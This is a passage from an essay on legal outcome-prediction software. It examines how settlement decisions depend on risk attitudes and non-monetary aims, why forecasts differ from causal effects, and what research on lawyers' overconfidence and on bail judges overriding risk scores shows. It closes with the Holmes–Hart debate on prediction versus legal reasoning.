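An error of eight percentage points would therefore reverse the decision, and a forecast in the middle of the range could easily be that far off. How much such an error matters depends on the offer. If the defendant had offered $50,000, the break-even probability would be 20%, and the funder could refuse whether the true chance was 60% or 45%. An offer above $850,000 would beat even a certain win, because the trial costs $150,000, so the forecast would be worth nothing to the funder. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* shows more generally that a prediction has little value when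 one action is best whatever happens.

Now suppose the claim belongs to a person with $200,000 in savings. They would have $1,050,000 after a win, $50,000 after a loss and $600,000 after accepting the offer. Most people would value the trial at less than $450,000, because losing most of their savings would hurt more than an equal gain would help.

Economists represent this with a utility function, which converts wealth into a score that rises more slowly as wealth grows. A common choice is the square root of wealth. Winning then scores about 1,025 and losing about 224, so a 60% chance of winning gives an average score of about 704. Having about $496,000 for certain gives the same score. As the plaintiff already has $200,000, any offer above about $296,000 is better than going to trial. The plaintiff should therefore accept the $400,000, and refusing it would make sense only if the forecast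 chance of winning were above about 69%.

So at any forecast between 55% and 69%, the funder should refuse the offer and this plaintiff should accept it. *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (Shavell, 2026) describes avoiding the costs and risks of trial as the most obvious effect of settling, and this plaintiff gives up some expected money to avoid the risk. Software that multiplies the award by the probability and recommends the better option gives every client the advice that suits the funder, because it ignores how much the client wants to avoid risk.

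The square root is only an illustration, since nobody knows their own utility function. A lawyer would learn more by asking the client what life would be like with $50,000 left.

The decision also depends on who pays the legal costs, and in England the loser generally pays both sides'. If the defendant also expects to spend $150,000, the funder's break-even probability falls slightly, to 54%, because a winner gets its costs back. But the difference between winning and losing grows from $1,000,000 to $1,300,000. The plaintiff with $200,000 in savings would owe $300,000 after a loss and could not pay it.

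### Aims that money misses

Some clients want things that the award doesn't include. If a company would pay $100,000 to keep its pricing out of open court, a trial effectively costs it $250,000 instead of $150,000, and the break-even probability rises to 65%. Someone whose former employer accused them of theft may want a judge to say publicly that they did nothing wrong. If that is worth $200,000 to them on top of the award, they should refuse the offer if their forecast chance of winning is above 46%.

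Precedent is harder to value because it can help or hurt the funder. Suppose the funder holds ten similar claims. If a win would make each of them worth $50,000 more and a loss would change nothing, the break-even probability drops to 37%. If a loss would also make each of them worth $50,000 less, the break-even probability is 52.5%, close to the original figure. A lawyer who mentions only the favourable precedent is therefore giving bad advice.

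| Who decides on the $400,000 offer | Break-even probability | Best answer at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Funder interested only in the money | 55% | Refuse |
| The same funder, if the loser pays all costs | 54% | Refuse |
| Funder with ten similar claims that could gain or lose | 52.5% | Refuse |
| Plaintiff with $200,000 in savings | 69% | Accept |
| Plaintiff with $2,000,000 in savings | 58% | Refuse |
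| Company that would pay $100,000 for privacy | 65% | Accept |
| Claimant who values vindication at $200,000 | 46% | Refuse |

Whether setting a precedent is a reason to sue also depends on who is bringing the case. Shavell describes a factory whose pollution may cause cancer. Proving the link could cost one victim more than their claim is worth, but it would make it easy for many other victims to sue. A campaign group might bring the case for that reason, while the victim, who gains nothing from the later lawsuits, might reasonably decide not to sue.

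The dollar values in these examples are invented. Few clients could put a figure on privacy or vindication, and some would object to being asked. A lawyer can still use the arithmetic to work out how large the figure would have to be to change the decision. At a 60% forecast, a company interested only in money and privacy should accept the offer if privacy is worth more than $50,000 to it, and many companies could say whether it is without knowing the exact value.

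A forecast may also be about the wrong thing. Prat gives the example of a university that uses software to predict applicants' grades. The university wants graduates who will add to its reputation and finances decades later, and nobody knows exactly how grades relate to that. Similarly, the supplier may care less about winning than about whether other customers will still buy from a company that sues. Prat doubts that more data can solve this kind of problem and suggests theory or qualitative research.

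### A forecast is not the effect of a choice

A second gap would remain even if the client had a precise value for every outcome. A forecast estimates how a case like this one will end, given what lawyers in such cases usually do. A lawyer deciding whether to file a motion needs to know what filing it would change. Machine learning "does not establish causal relationships", as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

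The rate at which a judge grants a motion does not measure how much filing it improves a defendant's chance of winning, because some defendants would have won without it. Suppose a judge has granted 60 of 100 motions for summary judgment by defendants. Of the 60 successful defendants, 45 would have won at trial anyway, and 10 of the 40 whose motions failed went on to win at trial. In total, 70 of the 100 defendants won, compared with 55 who would have won if none had filed. Filing therefore raised the chance of winning by 15 percentage points, a quarter of the 60% grant rate.

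The motion may still have been worth filing, because it saved 45 defendants the cost of a trial they would have won. But nobody can tell this from the court's records, which contain only the 60 motions granted and the 40 denied. The 60 defendants whose motions were granted never went to trial, so there is no record of how they would have done. The 100 defendants are also not typical, since lawyers tend to file this motion when they think it will succeed. If the next client's case is weaker than theirs, even the 60% estimate of the chance of getting the motion granted is too high.

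Settled cases are also missing from the record, and Shavell gives an example of how badly this can mislead a client. Suppose 99% of defendants were negligent and 1% have evidence that clears them, but plaintiffs can't tell which is which and demand nearly the full amount from everyone. Only the innocent defendants refuse to pay, so defendants win every trial. A negligent defendant who refused to settle because of that record would lose.

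When a model forecasts whether a case will settle, as the one in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* does, it is partly forecasting the client's own decision. The client therefore can't use a 50% chance of settlement to decide whether to settle. The figure might help an outsider, such as an insurer estimating how many of its claims will settle this year.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of a choice, for instance when chance determines which cases get which treatment. The grant rates a product reports are not such estimates. That doesn't mean lawyers can estimate the effect themselves, because they haven't seen the trials that never happened either. In Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb described the impossibility of seeing such alternatives as a limit on prediction. One of the hosts replied that humans have the same problem, and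 Goldfarb agreed.

### If the forecast were never wrong

We can test the "only data" argument by imagining software that always predicts the outcome correctly and asking what is left to decide. Agrawal and colleagues do this in their 2019 model and find that perfect prediction has no value without judgment.

An example illustrates their result. A person chooses between a safe action worth 50 and a risky one worth either 100 or 0. The world is in one of two equally likely states, and in each state, independently, the risky action has a 40% chance of being worth 100. Without further thought, the risky action is worth 40 on average, so the person plays safe and gets 50. Learning the state from a forecast doesn't help, because the risky action is still worth 40 on average. If they work out what the risky action is worth in each state but have no forecast, they get 58 on average. If they do both,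 they get 70 on average, ignoring the time it takes to think.

The result assumes that someone who hasn't exercised judgment knows nothing about which outcome is better for them. That can be true in law. A woman who knows she would win a claim against her brother over their parents' house may have no idea whether she wants to win. But in most commercial claims, everyone knows that winning $1,000,000 is better than losing, so perfect prediction would be very valuable even to a client who hadn't exercised any judgment.

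A perfectly accurate prediction would settle the matter in the example of the $400,000 offer. If the software predicted a win, the trial would be worth $850,000, and both the funder and the plaintiff with $200,000 in savings should refuse the offer. If it predicted a loss, both should accept. Their attitudes to risk would not matter, because there would be no risk. Lawyers now help clients decide how much risk to take, and that work exists only because forecasts are imperfect. It would shrink as forecasts improved, but much of it would remain with a model that is right 61% of the time.

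A client's other aims would still matter even if the outcome were certain. A company that valued its privacy at more than $450,000 should accept the offer even if it knew it would win. A client might also decide not to enforce a claim that would bankrupt a small customer, and a lawyer might advise against enforcing it.

The client would also have to choose what to ask the software. Even a correct prediction that the case will settle for $520,000 is not enough to decide whether to accept $400,000 today. To be useful, the software would have to predict how each possible move would affect the outcome. The remaining work would be to think of moves and decide which result was best. That is much less than lawyers do today, and the client could do some of it alone.

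### Payoffs written down in advance

The main objection to the "only data" argument is that someone has to supply the payoffs, but not in every case. Once the funder has decided to count only money, a program can apply the break-even formula to every offer. The funder's managers exercised judgement when they chose the formula, but after that each forecast leads to an answer without anyone thinking about it. It would be odd to call such a forecast just one more piece of information for a professional to weigh.

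Agrawal and colleagues accept much of this. In the 2019 paper they explain that automation requires people to encode their judgment in the machine. They argue that driverless vehicles are possible because people can describe fairly easily what a vehicle should do in each situation, and better prediction makes it possible to identify which situation the vehicle is in.

They also speculate about which decisions people would keep. Machines would handle common situations, because people have seen them often enough to know the best response. Machines would also handle situations that nobody can predict, because the sensible response is a default, which a program can apply. People would handle the situations in between, which the software can predict but which are too rare for anyone to have written a rule.

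This goes against the usual view that machines will take the simple cases and leave people the complex ones. The model fits a high-volume insurer reasonably well, since the insurer could settle every small claim with an uncertain forecast near its average value and lose little. It is a poor fit for large disputes because it assumes that thinking about an unpredictable situation isn't worthwhile. A client with an unpredictable $50 million patent case has good reason to pay someone to think about it.

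### Why a careful lawyer might let the number decide

In the 2018 paper's model, a person has formal authority over many kinds of decision, and judgment means noticing a hidden opportunity or cost that the prediction misses. The more kinds of decision the person monitors, the less they notice in each, which is a more awkward result for lawyers who say that they always make the decision themselves.

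Suppose a lawyer has 100 settlement offers to review this month, 20 on large claims and 80 on small ones. One in ten claims of each size has a hidden problem that would change the advice, and catching it saves $200,000 on a large claim or $10,000 on a small one. If the lawyer reviews all 100 offers, they have to rush and catch a fifth of the problems, which saves $96,000 on average. If they review only the 20 offers on large claims, they catch half of the problems there, which saves $200,000 on average.

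The lawyer should therefore leave the 80 small claims to the software, even though a quick look at each would have saved $16,000 in total. Agrawal and colleagues say that the machine then has "real authority" over those decisions, while the person keeps formal authority. They find that this can happen even where human input would have improved the decision. People leave a wider range of decisions to the machine as high-value decisions become more common, because they then have more reason to concentrate on those. Under certain conditions, they also leave it a wider range as its predictions improve.

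In this model, the forecast determines the advice in 80 cases even though the lawyer uses limited time well and is neither lazy nor too trusting of computers. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how many lawyers behave this way. It also makes the generous assumption that human judgment is accurate. But it is enough to show that a lawyer can formally decide every case while the forecast determines the advice in most of them.

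The same paper shows that better forecasts make judgment more useful for finding unexpected drawbacks of going to trial. Without a forecast, a cautious client settles, and only an unexpected advantage of going to trial could change their mind. With a forecast that they will win, the client plans to go to trial, and what could now change their mind is an unexpected drawback, such as a defendant who cannot pay the award. A lawyer who receives an encouraging prediction should therefore spend more time looking for reasons to settle than for more reasons to go to trial.

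### Rules that miss things

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since become more doubtful about full automation. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) separates "payoff judgment", knowing what to do in a given situation, from "opportunity judgment", noticing that something could be improved. An automated system needs both kinds of judgment in advance, and they assume it will be somewhat worse at both than a person who can adapt to the task.

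Small differences in noticing opportunities add up, because in this model the work ends when nobody can find another improvement. In a lawsuit, an improvement might be a new claim to add, or the discovery that the other side would rather supply goods than pay cash. A person who finds the next improvement 80% of the time makes four on average before getting stuck, while a system that finds it 72% of the time makes about 2.6. Leaving aside the value of time, each of the system's improvements would have to be worth more than one and a half times as much as the person's to make up for this.

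The 2025 paper also concludes that better tools can make full automation less attractive, because they make the people who use them more productive. This is less convincing for outcome predictions, because in the paper's model better tools help the person but do not improve the automated system. A more accurate forecast would improve the funder's automatic rule as much as it would help a lawyer, and perhaps more, since the rule has no other source of information.

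A person doesn't have to write down the payoffs, either. The software could record each time a lawyer advises a client to accept an offer that the formula would refuse, and learn when lawyers do this. The 2018 paper forecasts that prediction will replace some judgment in this way. It also lists obstacles, including rare events, privacy and workers who sabotage the training to avoid being replaced. All three seem likely in law, where the biggest cases are rare and the advice is confidential.

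In the Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb accepts that judgment can become predictable with enough data, but adds that people's tastes change and much of what they want is implicit. The hosts suggest that current models may already have some judgment. Goldfarb replies that as long as a model is imperfect, someone has to decide what to do about its errors.

Goldfarb also warns that an organisation that chooses an AI vendor lets that vendor decide what matters. A law firm does this when it buys software that recommends "settle" or "fight", because the vendor has already decided how to value each outcome. The firm should at least ask whether the vendor assumed a client with hundreds of cases or a client with one.

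### Which legal decisions fit a rule

Rules work best for an organisation that has many similar claims, each small compared with its total wealth, and that cares about nearly nothing but money. Insurers handling minor car accidents and companies collecting debts both fit this description. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* cites research showing that low-value, routine claims dominate American state courts, and that high-volume companies often bring them against people without lawyers. A debt collector could quickly write down its payoffs and let software decide which debtors to sue and what to accept from them.

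For the debtor in the same case, this may be the only lawsuit of their life, and losing could mean missing the rent. The company's formula includes none of this, so software could reasonably make the company's decision while the debtor badly needed advice.

For someone with a single case, writing a rule also does not reduce the judgement needed. The plaintiff with $200,000 in savings would have to weigh the risk, the cost and the years of waiting to choose a minimum figure, and once they had chosen it, they would have made the decision. Software might make this easier by asking good questions, which a general language model can do, but the plaintiff would still have to answer them.

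Some decisions are hard to reduce to a rule, even for large organisations. A dispute over where a child should live has no award to put in the formula, and the parents may disagree about what a good result would be. A test case that could change the law for a whole industry may have no close precedent from which to estimate the payoffs. Routine motions seem better suited to a rule because they are frequent and their costs are easy to state, but the rule would still need an estimate of the motion's effect, which the grant rate doesn't provide, as the example of the judge showed.

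Many commercial disputes fall somewhere in between, and lawyers already use simple rules in them. Before a mediation, a client often authorizes its lawyer to accept any offer above a minimum figure. This works for the same reason that contracts do, and has the same weakness. Agrawal and colleagues compare programming with writing a contract, and cite the economist Jean Tirole's point that the parties may fail to plan for something they could have foreseen, such as a rise in the price of oil. The supplier could tell its lawyer to accept anything above $240,000. If its largest customer then went bankrupt, the supplier might need money so badly that $180,000 would be a good offer, and the lawyer would have to find this out before refusing it.

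## Whether the lawyer's own knowledge improves on the model

Suppose the supplier's lawyer discovers that someone forged the delivery records the claim depends on. The lawyer should then ignore the software's 60% estimate. Lawyers can point to cases like this as a reason for them to make the final decision, even when the client's payoffs are simple enough to put in a formula. A lawyer who has met the client and read the emails may know things that are missing from the data the developer gave the model.

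A lawyer with information the model lacks can improve on its forecast only by recognising which facts should change the forecast, and then changing it by roughly the right amount.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in a 1954 book comparing clinical judgement with statistical prediction. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a cast. We should drop the formula's forecast, because broken legs are too rare to have been included in the formula and their effect on cinema visits is obvious.

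Few facts in a lawsuit are like that. The strength of a new fact depends on how much more common it is in cases that win than in cases that lose:

new odds = old odds × (share of winning cases with the fact / share of losing cases with the fact)

Suppose the model gives a supplier a 60% chance of winning, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the lawyer then finds forged records, and these turn up in 1 of every 1,000 cases that suppliers win and 50 of every 1,000 that they lose, the odds fall to 0.03 to 1, a chance of about 3%. If the lawyer learns instead that the supplier's main witness is persuasive, and 30% of winning suppliers have such a witness compared with 20% of losing ones, the chance rises from 60% to 69%. Many of the past cases behind the 60% had persuasive witnesses too. A lawyer who raised the estimate to 90% would be assuming that persuasive witnesses are six times as common among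 winning suppliers as among losing ones.

The lawyer must also avoid counting a fact twice. If the model has already lowered its forecast because the customer complained about the goods in writing, the complaint is no reason to lower it further.

Research on clinical and statistical prediction suggests that people make exceptions to statistical predictions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 review that when clinicians were free to override the statistical prediction, they did so wrongly more often than rightly. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of expert and statistical predictions, mostly about health and behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies.

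A lawyer who is skilled at spotting exceptions can still make a model's predictions less accurate by overriding them. Suppose a model predicts a win in 100 cases and is right in 90. The lawyer picks out 20 as exceptions, and 5 of them are among the 10 losses, compared with about 2 if the lawyer had picked at random. But the lawyer has also changed 15 correct predictions into wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If the model had been right in only 60 cases, a lawyer whose 20 exceptions included 12 of the 40 losses would have raised accuracy to 64%. The supplier's lawyer therefore has more room to improve on a forecast of 60% than on one of 90%.

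### How well lawyers forecast

In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) tested lawyers' forecasts in real cases. They asked litigators across the United States to choose a case due for trial within about a year, state the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimate their chance of achieving it. In the 481 cases the researchers could follow to the end, the lawyers had given themselves a 64% chance on average, and they met their goals 57% of the time.

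The errors were larger at the extremes. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower estimated 27% on average and succeeded 48% of the time. Civil lawyers who were more than 75% confident estimated 81% on average and succeeded 63% of the time. The two groups differed by 54 points in confidence but only about 15 points in success, though the comparison is rough because the first group includes criminal lawyers. When a lawyer tells a client that the chance of success is 80%, the actual chance is probably closer to 60%.

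Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than less experienced lawyers. But years in practice are a crude measure of experience, and an earlier Dutch study found that criminal lawyers who specialised were better calibrated than generalists. Asking lawyers to list reasons why they might fail didn't reduce their confidence, which averaged 64% with or without the list.

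These lawyers were forecasting whether they would meet goals they had chosen themselves, which is not quite the same as forecasting rulings. Of the cases, 59% settled, so a lawyer could sometimes meet a goal by negotiating well. The study shows that lawyers are overconfident, but it doesn't show that software would have done better, because nobody ran a model on the same cases.

In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) studied 2,054 California cases that went to trial or arbitration after settlement negotiations failed. They compared each result with the two sides' last offers, and counted a client and lawyer's refusal of an offer as an error if the result was no better for the client. Plaintiffs made this error in 61% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100, while defendants made it in 24%, but at an average cost of $1.14 million.

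The 61% can include plaintiffs who were well advised. The litigation funder in the earlier example was right to refuse $400,000 when it had a 60% chance of winning $1,000,000. It would still lose 40% of such cases, and Kiser and colleagues would count every loss as an error. Their figures imply that plaintiffs were offered about $112,000 on average and awarded about $536,000. Refusing paid off on average, at least before legal costs, because a minority of plaintiffs won very large sums. The defendants' errors are more worrying because defendants were usually right to refuse but lost heavily when they were wrong.

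Trueman, writing for the International Academy of Mediators, objects that some lawyers define success in other ways and would try the same cases again. The previous section gave several good reasons for a client to do so, but they don't seem to explain many of these trials. Kiser and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 735 lawyers in similar cases, only three of whom gave a desire for vindication as the reason their case went to trial.

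The best direct comparison of lawyers and a model is still the Supreme Court study in which a model using six facts about each case beat legal experts. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004), by members of the same team, shows where each side did well. The experts were worst at predicting Justice O'Connor, who often had the deciding vote. Most of those who answered a survey thought it unimportant who the parties were or which court the case came from, although the model used both. They put great weight on a few leading precedents, while the model gave equal weight to all 628 of the justices' earlier cases.

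The experts did better than the model in the eight cases about the powers of courts. One was about whether a statute stopped a defendant from moving a case from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the justices would unanimously uphold the lower court, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. These cases probably depended on the wording of a statute or a particular precedent, which the experts could read but the model couldn't. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a lawyer's knowledge is most useful when the dispute depends on a narrow point of law.

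### Knowing a case from one side

The Supreme Court experts had no client, but a lawyer in an ordinary case learns most of the private facts while working for one party, and this affects the lawyer's forecast.

In 1993, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned students to play the plaintiff or the defendant in the same dispute. After about half an hour of preparation, each side tended to overestimate the strength of its case, which made settlement harder. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) tested whether advocates arguing a point of law show the same bias. The 391 participants, mostly second-year students at two leading American law schools, held mock Supreme Court arguments in an insider trading case. Each represented the government or the defendant, or played a justice.

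More than half of the students arguing for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those arguing for the defendant. The students playing justices fell in between. Most had received their role no more than about 40 minutes earlier. Roles were assigned at random, so the gap can't come from students choosing the side they already believed in. Both sides had the same materials, so it can't come from private facts either. Reminding some students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

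Students are not practising lawyers, who have reputations to protect and may have learned from past mistakes. But *Insightful or Wishful* found that real lawyers were overconfident too, which is consistent with the bias persisting in practice. A stronger exercise might reduce it. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment in which people playing the parties wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, and this removed the bias. A similar exercise failed with the lawyers in *Insightful or Wishful*, so a firm shouldn't assume that a checklist will fix the problem.

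Lawyers also misjudge cases for reasons other than bias toward the client. *How Lawyers' Intuitions Prolong Litigation* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2013) cites several studies in which experienced lawyers put widely different values on the same case. If one lawyer values a claim at $100,000 and another at $300,000 on the same information, at least one of them is far off.

### Bail judges who override a risk score

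None of these studies shows what happens when a professional sees a forecast and departs from it. The best evidence on that comes from American bail judges, who also have to decide when a case is an exception.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York City bail cases and simulated using it to decide whom to release. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 25% without detaining more people, or reduce the number of people detained by up to 42% with no increase in crime. In their data, "crime" mainly means missed court dates.

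Such comparisons are difficult because we can't observe whether detained defendants would have missed court, and because judges may have different aims from the model or know something that isn't in the data. Rambachan points out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022) that the New York comparison pools all the judges, so it supports conclusions about their predictions only if the judges share the same aims and have equally good private information.

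Rambachan instead tests each judge separately. The test compares two groups of defendants who differ only in ways that should affect the prediction, such as their record of missing court. The judge fails if the people released from the first group missed court more often than the people detained from the second group possibly could have. Neither private information nor unusual aims can explain such choices, so the judge must be making systematic mistakes. At least 20% of New York judges failed this test. The true share making such mistakes could be higher, because the test detects them only when nothing else could explain the judge's choices.

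The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, whom the judges treated too much alike. Letting an algorithm make only those decisions did at least as well as the judges by every measure Rambachan used. Letting it make all the decisions could be better or worse, depending on the weight given to missed court dates and to detention. A law firm might cautiously follow a similar approach, asking its lawyers for a strong reason before they depart from a near-certain forecast and giving them more freedom when the forecast is less certain.

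In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) analysed 37,855 cases before 62 judges who could see a risk score, in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

To separate skill at prediction from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. The judge had jailed some of the low-scoring defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could make a rough estimate from similar defendants whose judges released nearly everyone below a given score.

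Judges' overrides of the algorithm made the predictions worse on average. The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges were no more experienced than the weaker ones and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they seem to have used different information. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted when a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, detaining more low-risk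 people with no detectable improvement in their results.

### What only the lawyer knows

The evidence about bail judges may not apply to lawyers. The judges in that city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, while the supplier's lawyer can spend days with the documents, question the supplier's witnesses and ask the customer's former employees what happened. A model limited to the court record, like the one in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, has little of this information. A Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) column on lawyers' overconfidence predicts that experienced readers will be sceptical because they "know a good case when they see it", meaning one with solid witnesses, documented evidence and a great story to tell.

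This is a good reply, but it mixes two kinds of knowledge. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes a model's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded data, and a judge's as g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant information that the model lacks and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. One conversation with a witness can supply both U and ε. The lawyer may learn that the witness signed a false invoice, which belongs in U, and also come away feeling that the witness is likeable, which may be mostly ε.

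Lawyers have a better chance of beating a model than bail judges do, because they have much more information that the model lacks (U). But the customer's lawyer has private facts as well, and each side may know the best evidence for its own case and little of the evidence against it. If the supplier's lawyer raises the forecast to 75% because of one set of private facts and the customer's lawyer lowers it to 45% because of another, they can't both be right.

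For now, the supplier's lawyer should adjust the model's 60% estimate for a fact that they can name, that someone else could check and that the model didn't have. Examples include a forged record or an email in which the customer admits that the goods were fine. A general sense that the case is strong doesn't justify much of a change, because confident lawyers are often wrong. Some lawyers may have intuitions good enough to deserve more weight, as some judges did, but a firm can't identify them by seniority or confidence.

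### How a firm could test its overrides

A firm could find out whether its lawyers improve on the model by recording forecasts and results. The lawyer writes down a forecast before seeing the model's, because otherwise nobody can later tell how much of the lawyer's figure came from the model. After seeing the model's forecast, the lawyer writes down a final one and the reason for any difference. Somebody else records the result, because lawyers misremember. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked lawyers afterwards, 66% said they had met their goal, but only 57% had met the one they originally stated.

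The record should contain probabilities, not just advice, because advice also depends on what the client stands to gain or lose. Similarly, Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed so that a judge's preferences would not affect the measure of skill.

Here is an invented record of five cases that reached a ruling. The scores are squared errors, as in the Brier score, so lower is better. A 60% forecast of a win scores 0.6² = 0.36 if the case is lost.

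| Model | Lawyer before | Lawyer after | Reason for departing | Result | Model's score | Lawyer's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 75% | Our witness is likeable | Loss | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | None | Win | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 65% | 30% | 20% | Client admits backdating a key invoice | Loss | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 60% | 55% | Opposing lawyer seems weak | Loss | 0.16 | 0.30 |
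| 55% | 75% | 70% | Judge seemed sympathetic | Win | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The model's forecasts and the lawyer's first forecasts both have an average score of 0.25. The lawyer's final forecasts average 0.22, which is better, so the gain came from combining the lawyer's knowledge with the model's figures. All of that gain comes from the backdated invoice. The lawyer's three departures from the model based on impressions made the forecasts worse overall, even though one of them was right. This lawyer would have done best by using the model's figure except when the client confessed to something.

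Five cases are too few to show any of this reliably. Suppose the model always gives 60%, the lawyer always changes it to 75%, and the true probability is 75%. The lawyer's average score would be better by only about 0.02, and the firm would need roughly 130 rulings for an improvement of that size to be twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. If one case in four reached a ruling, that would take more than 500 cases. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge and still found most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on.

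A firm is therefore more likely to learn which reasons deserve weight than which lawyers deserve it. It could pool all its lawyers' departures from the model's forecasts and compare those based on a document with those based on an impression of the judge. It could also start with motions, which produce rulings more often than whole cases do. A second lawyer who has read the file but doesn't represent the client could make a forecast too, which would help show how much of the first lawyer's error came from taking a side.

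The record would still have a gap, because cases that settled would have no ruling to check the forecasts against. The firm would learn much more about the departures that encouraged clients to fight than about those that led them to give up.

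## Forecasting a ruling and giving reasons for one

A firm that keeps this kind of record learns how well its lawyers predict rulings, but not how well they can say what the law requires, which may be a different skill. Some legal philosophers argue that legal judgement isn't a form of prediction. If they are right, forecasts could not fully replace it, however accurate they became.

### Holmes's bad man and Hart's judge

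The contrary view dates back at least to 1897, when Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law in *The Path of the Law* as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge and later a US Supreme Court justice, argued that people pay for legal advice because courts can take their money or put them in jail, and they want to know when that is likely to happen.

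Holmes asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to avoid fines and prison. Such a person needs only a forecast. To him, a duty to keep a contract means he will probably have to pay damages if he breaks it. On this view, outcome prediction is a better tool for a job lawyers already do.

The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that prediction can't describe what a judge does. A judge deciding whether a customer must pay a supplier treats the rule as a guide and the customer's breach as a justification for the ruling, rather than trying to guess their own ruling. In a passage that the legal philosopher Finnis quotes, Hart writes that a judge's statement that a rule is valid is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision".

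If a well-calibrated model gives an 80% chance that the judge will rule for the supplier, that forecast is not a reason to do so. If the judge always followed the model, its forecasts would come true regardless of the contract's terms. If the developer then retrained the model on those rulings, it would be learning from its own earlier output. The supplier's lawyer cannot use the forecast as an argument either, because the judge wants to know why the customer owes the money.

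Holmes didn't think that judges merely forecast either. He wrote that the logical form of a ruling hides a judgement about which of several competing policies matters more, and the judge may not be aware of making it. So Holmes and Hart were largely describing different jobs. Forecasting suits a lawyer who is telling a client the odds, but it is poorly suited to the work of a judge, or of the same lawyer when asking a judge to read a statute in a new way.

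Forecasting a ruling and giving reasons for one sometimes overlap. When American federal judges have to apply a state's law on a point that the state's highest court hasn't settled, they are supposed to predict how that court would rule. They do this by reading statutes and precedents, and they publish their reasoning. A federal judge who relied instead on the state justices' party membership might predict better but would attract fierce criticism.

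### The case against "behaviorism"

In *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) use this distinction to argue against outcome prediction. They mainly criticize the 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Aletras and colleagues, which reported 79% accuracy.

They begin by saying that a forecasting model represents a judge as a box that turns inputs into outputs. They compare this to predicting a storm's path across Lake Ontario from the records of 10,000 earlier clouds, without understanding the atmosphere. They call the approach behaviorism, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner's way of explaining behaviour by stimulus and response. This is a fair description of many models, but it isn't yet an objection, because a forecast can be useful to a sailor even if it doesn't explain the storm.

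Pasquale and Cashwell then argue that such models ignore meaning. The 2016 model counted groups of one to four words and clustered those that appeared in similar contexts. The most predictive cluster for one article of the human rights convention included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". They suspect that many of these patterns are accidents, like the close match between margarine consumption and the divorce rate in Maine. They suggest that someone with enough data on the judges' shirt buttons could also have raised accuracy from 50% to 79%.

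This part of the argument is weaker now, because testing a model on later cases catches most accidental patterns and current language models do far more than count words. But even a real pattern may be unusable in a legal argument. Stiglitz reports that the Supreme Court model learned that Justice Thomas, who says little during oral argument, tends to vote to reverse when Justice Sotomayor has criticised the side defending the lower court's ruling. A lawyer could not offer that in a brief as a reason to reverse. Holmes's lawyer leaves out that the client wore a white hat when making the contract, because the hat won't change what the court does. A statistical model would include the hat if clients in white hats won more often.

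The next premise is that a legal decision must not depend on irrelevant factors, and that everyone is entitled to a hearing on the facts of their own case. Aletras suggested that courts could use such a model to decide which applications to handle first. Pasquale and Cashwell reply that it might then move cases about sons ahead of cases about daughters, or Russians ahead of Poles, only because of which cases happened to be in the training data. This is their best point, but it applies only to courts. A lawyer who tells a client the odds isn't deciding the case, and would be failing the client by not mentioning a judge's known habits.

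Their last premise is that forecasts affect the legal system, since lawyers use them to choose which cases to pursue. Pasquale and Cashwell call predictive analytics an "engine of influence" as well as a camera. COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, has developed the same idea. In *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, a chapter for the project, McBride argues that predictions influence even lawyers who know the software isn't reasoning about law, because a prediction affects which options they consider. In a talk published by COHUBICOL, Laurence Diver adds that the "is" of past legal texts could become the "ought" of future ones, so that the law stops adapting to society.

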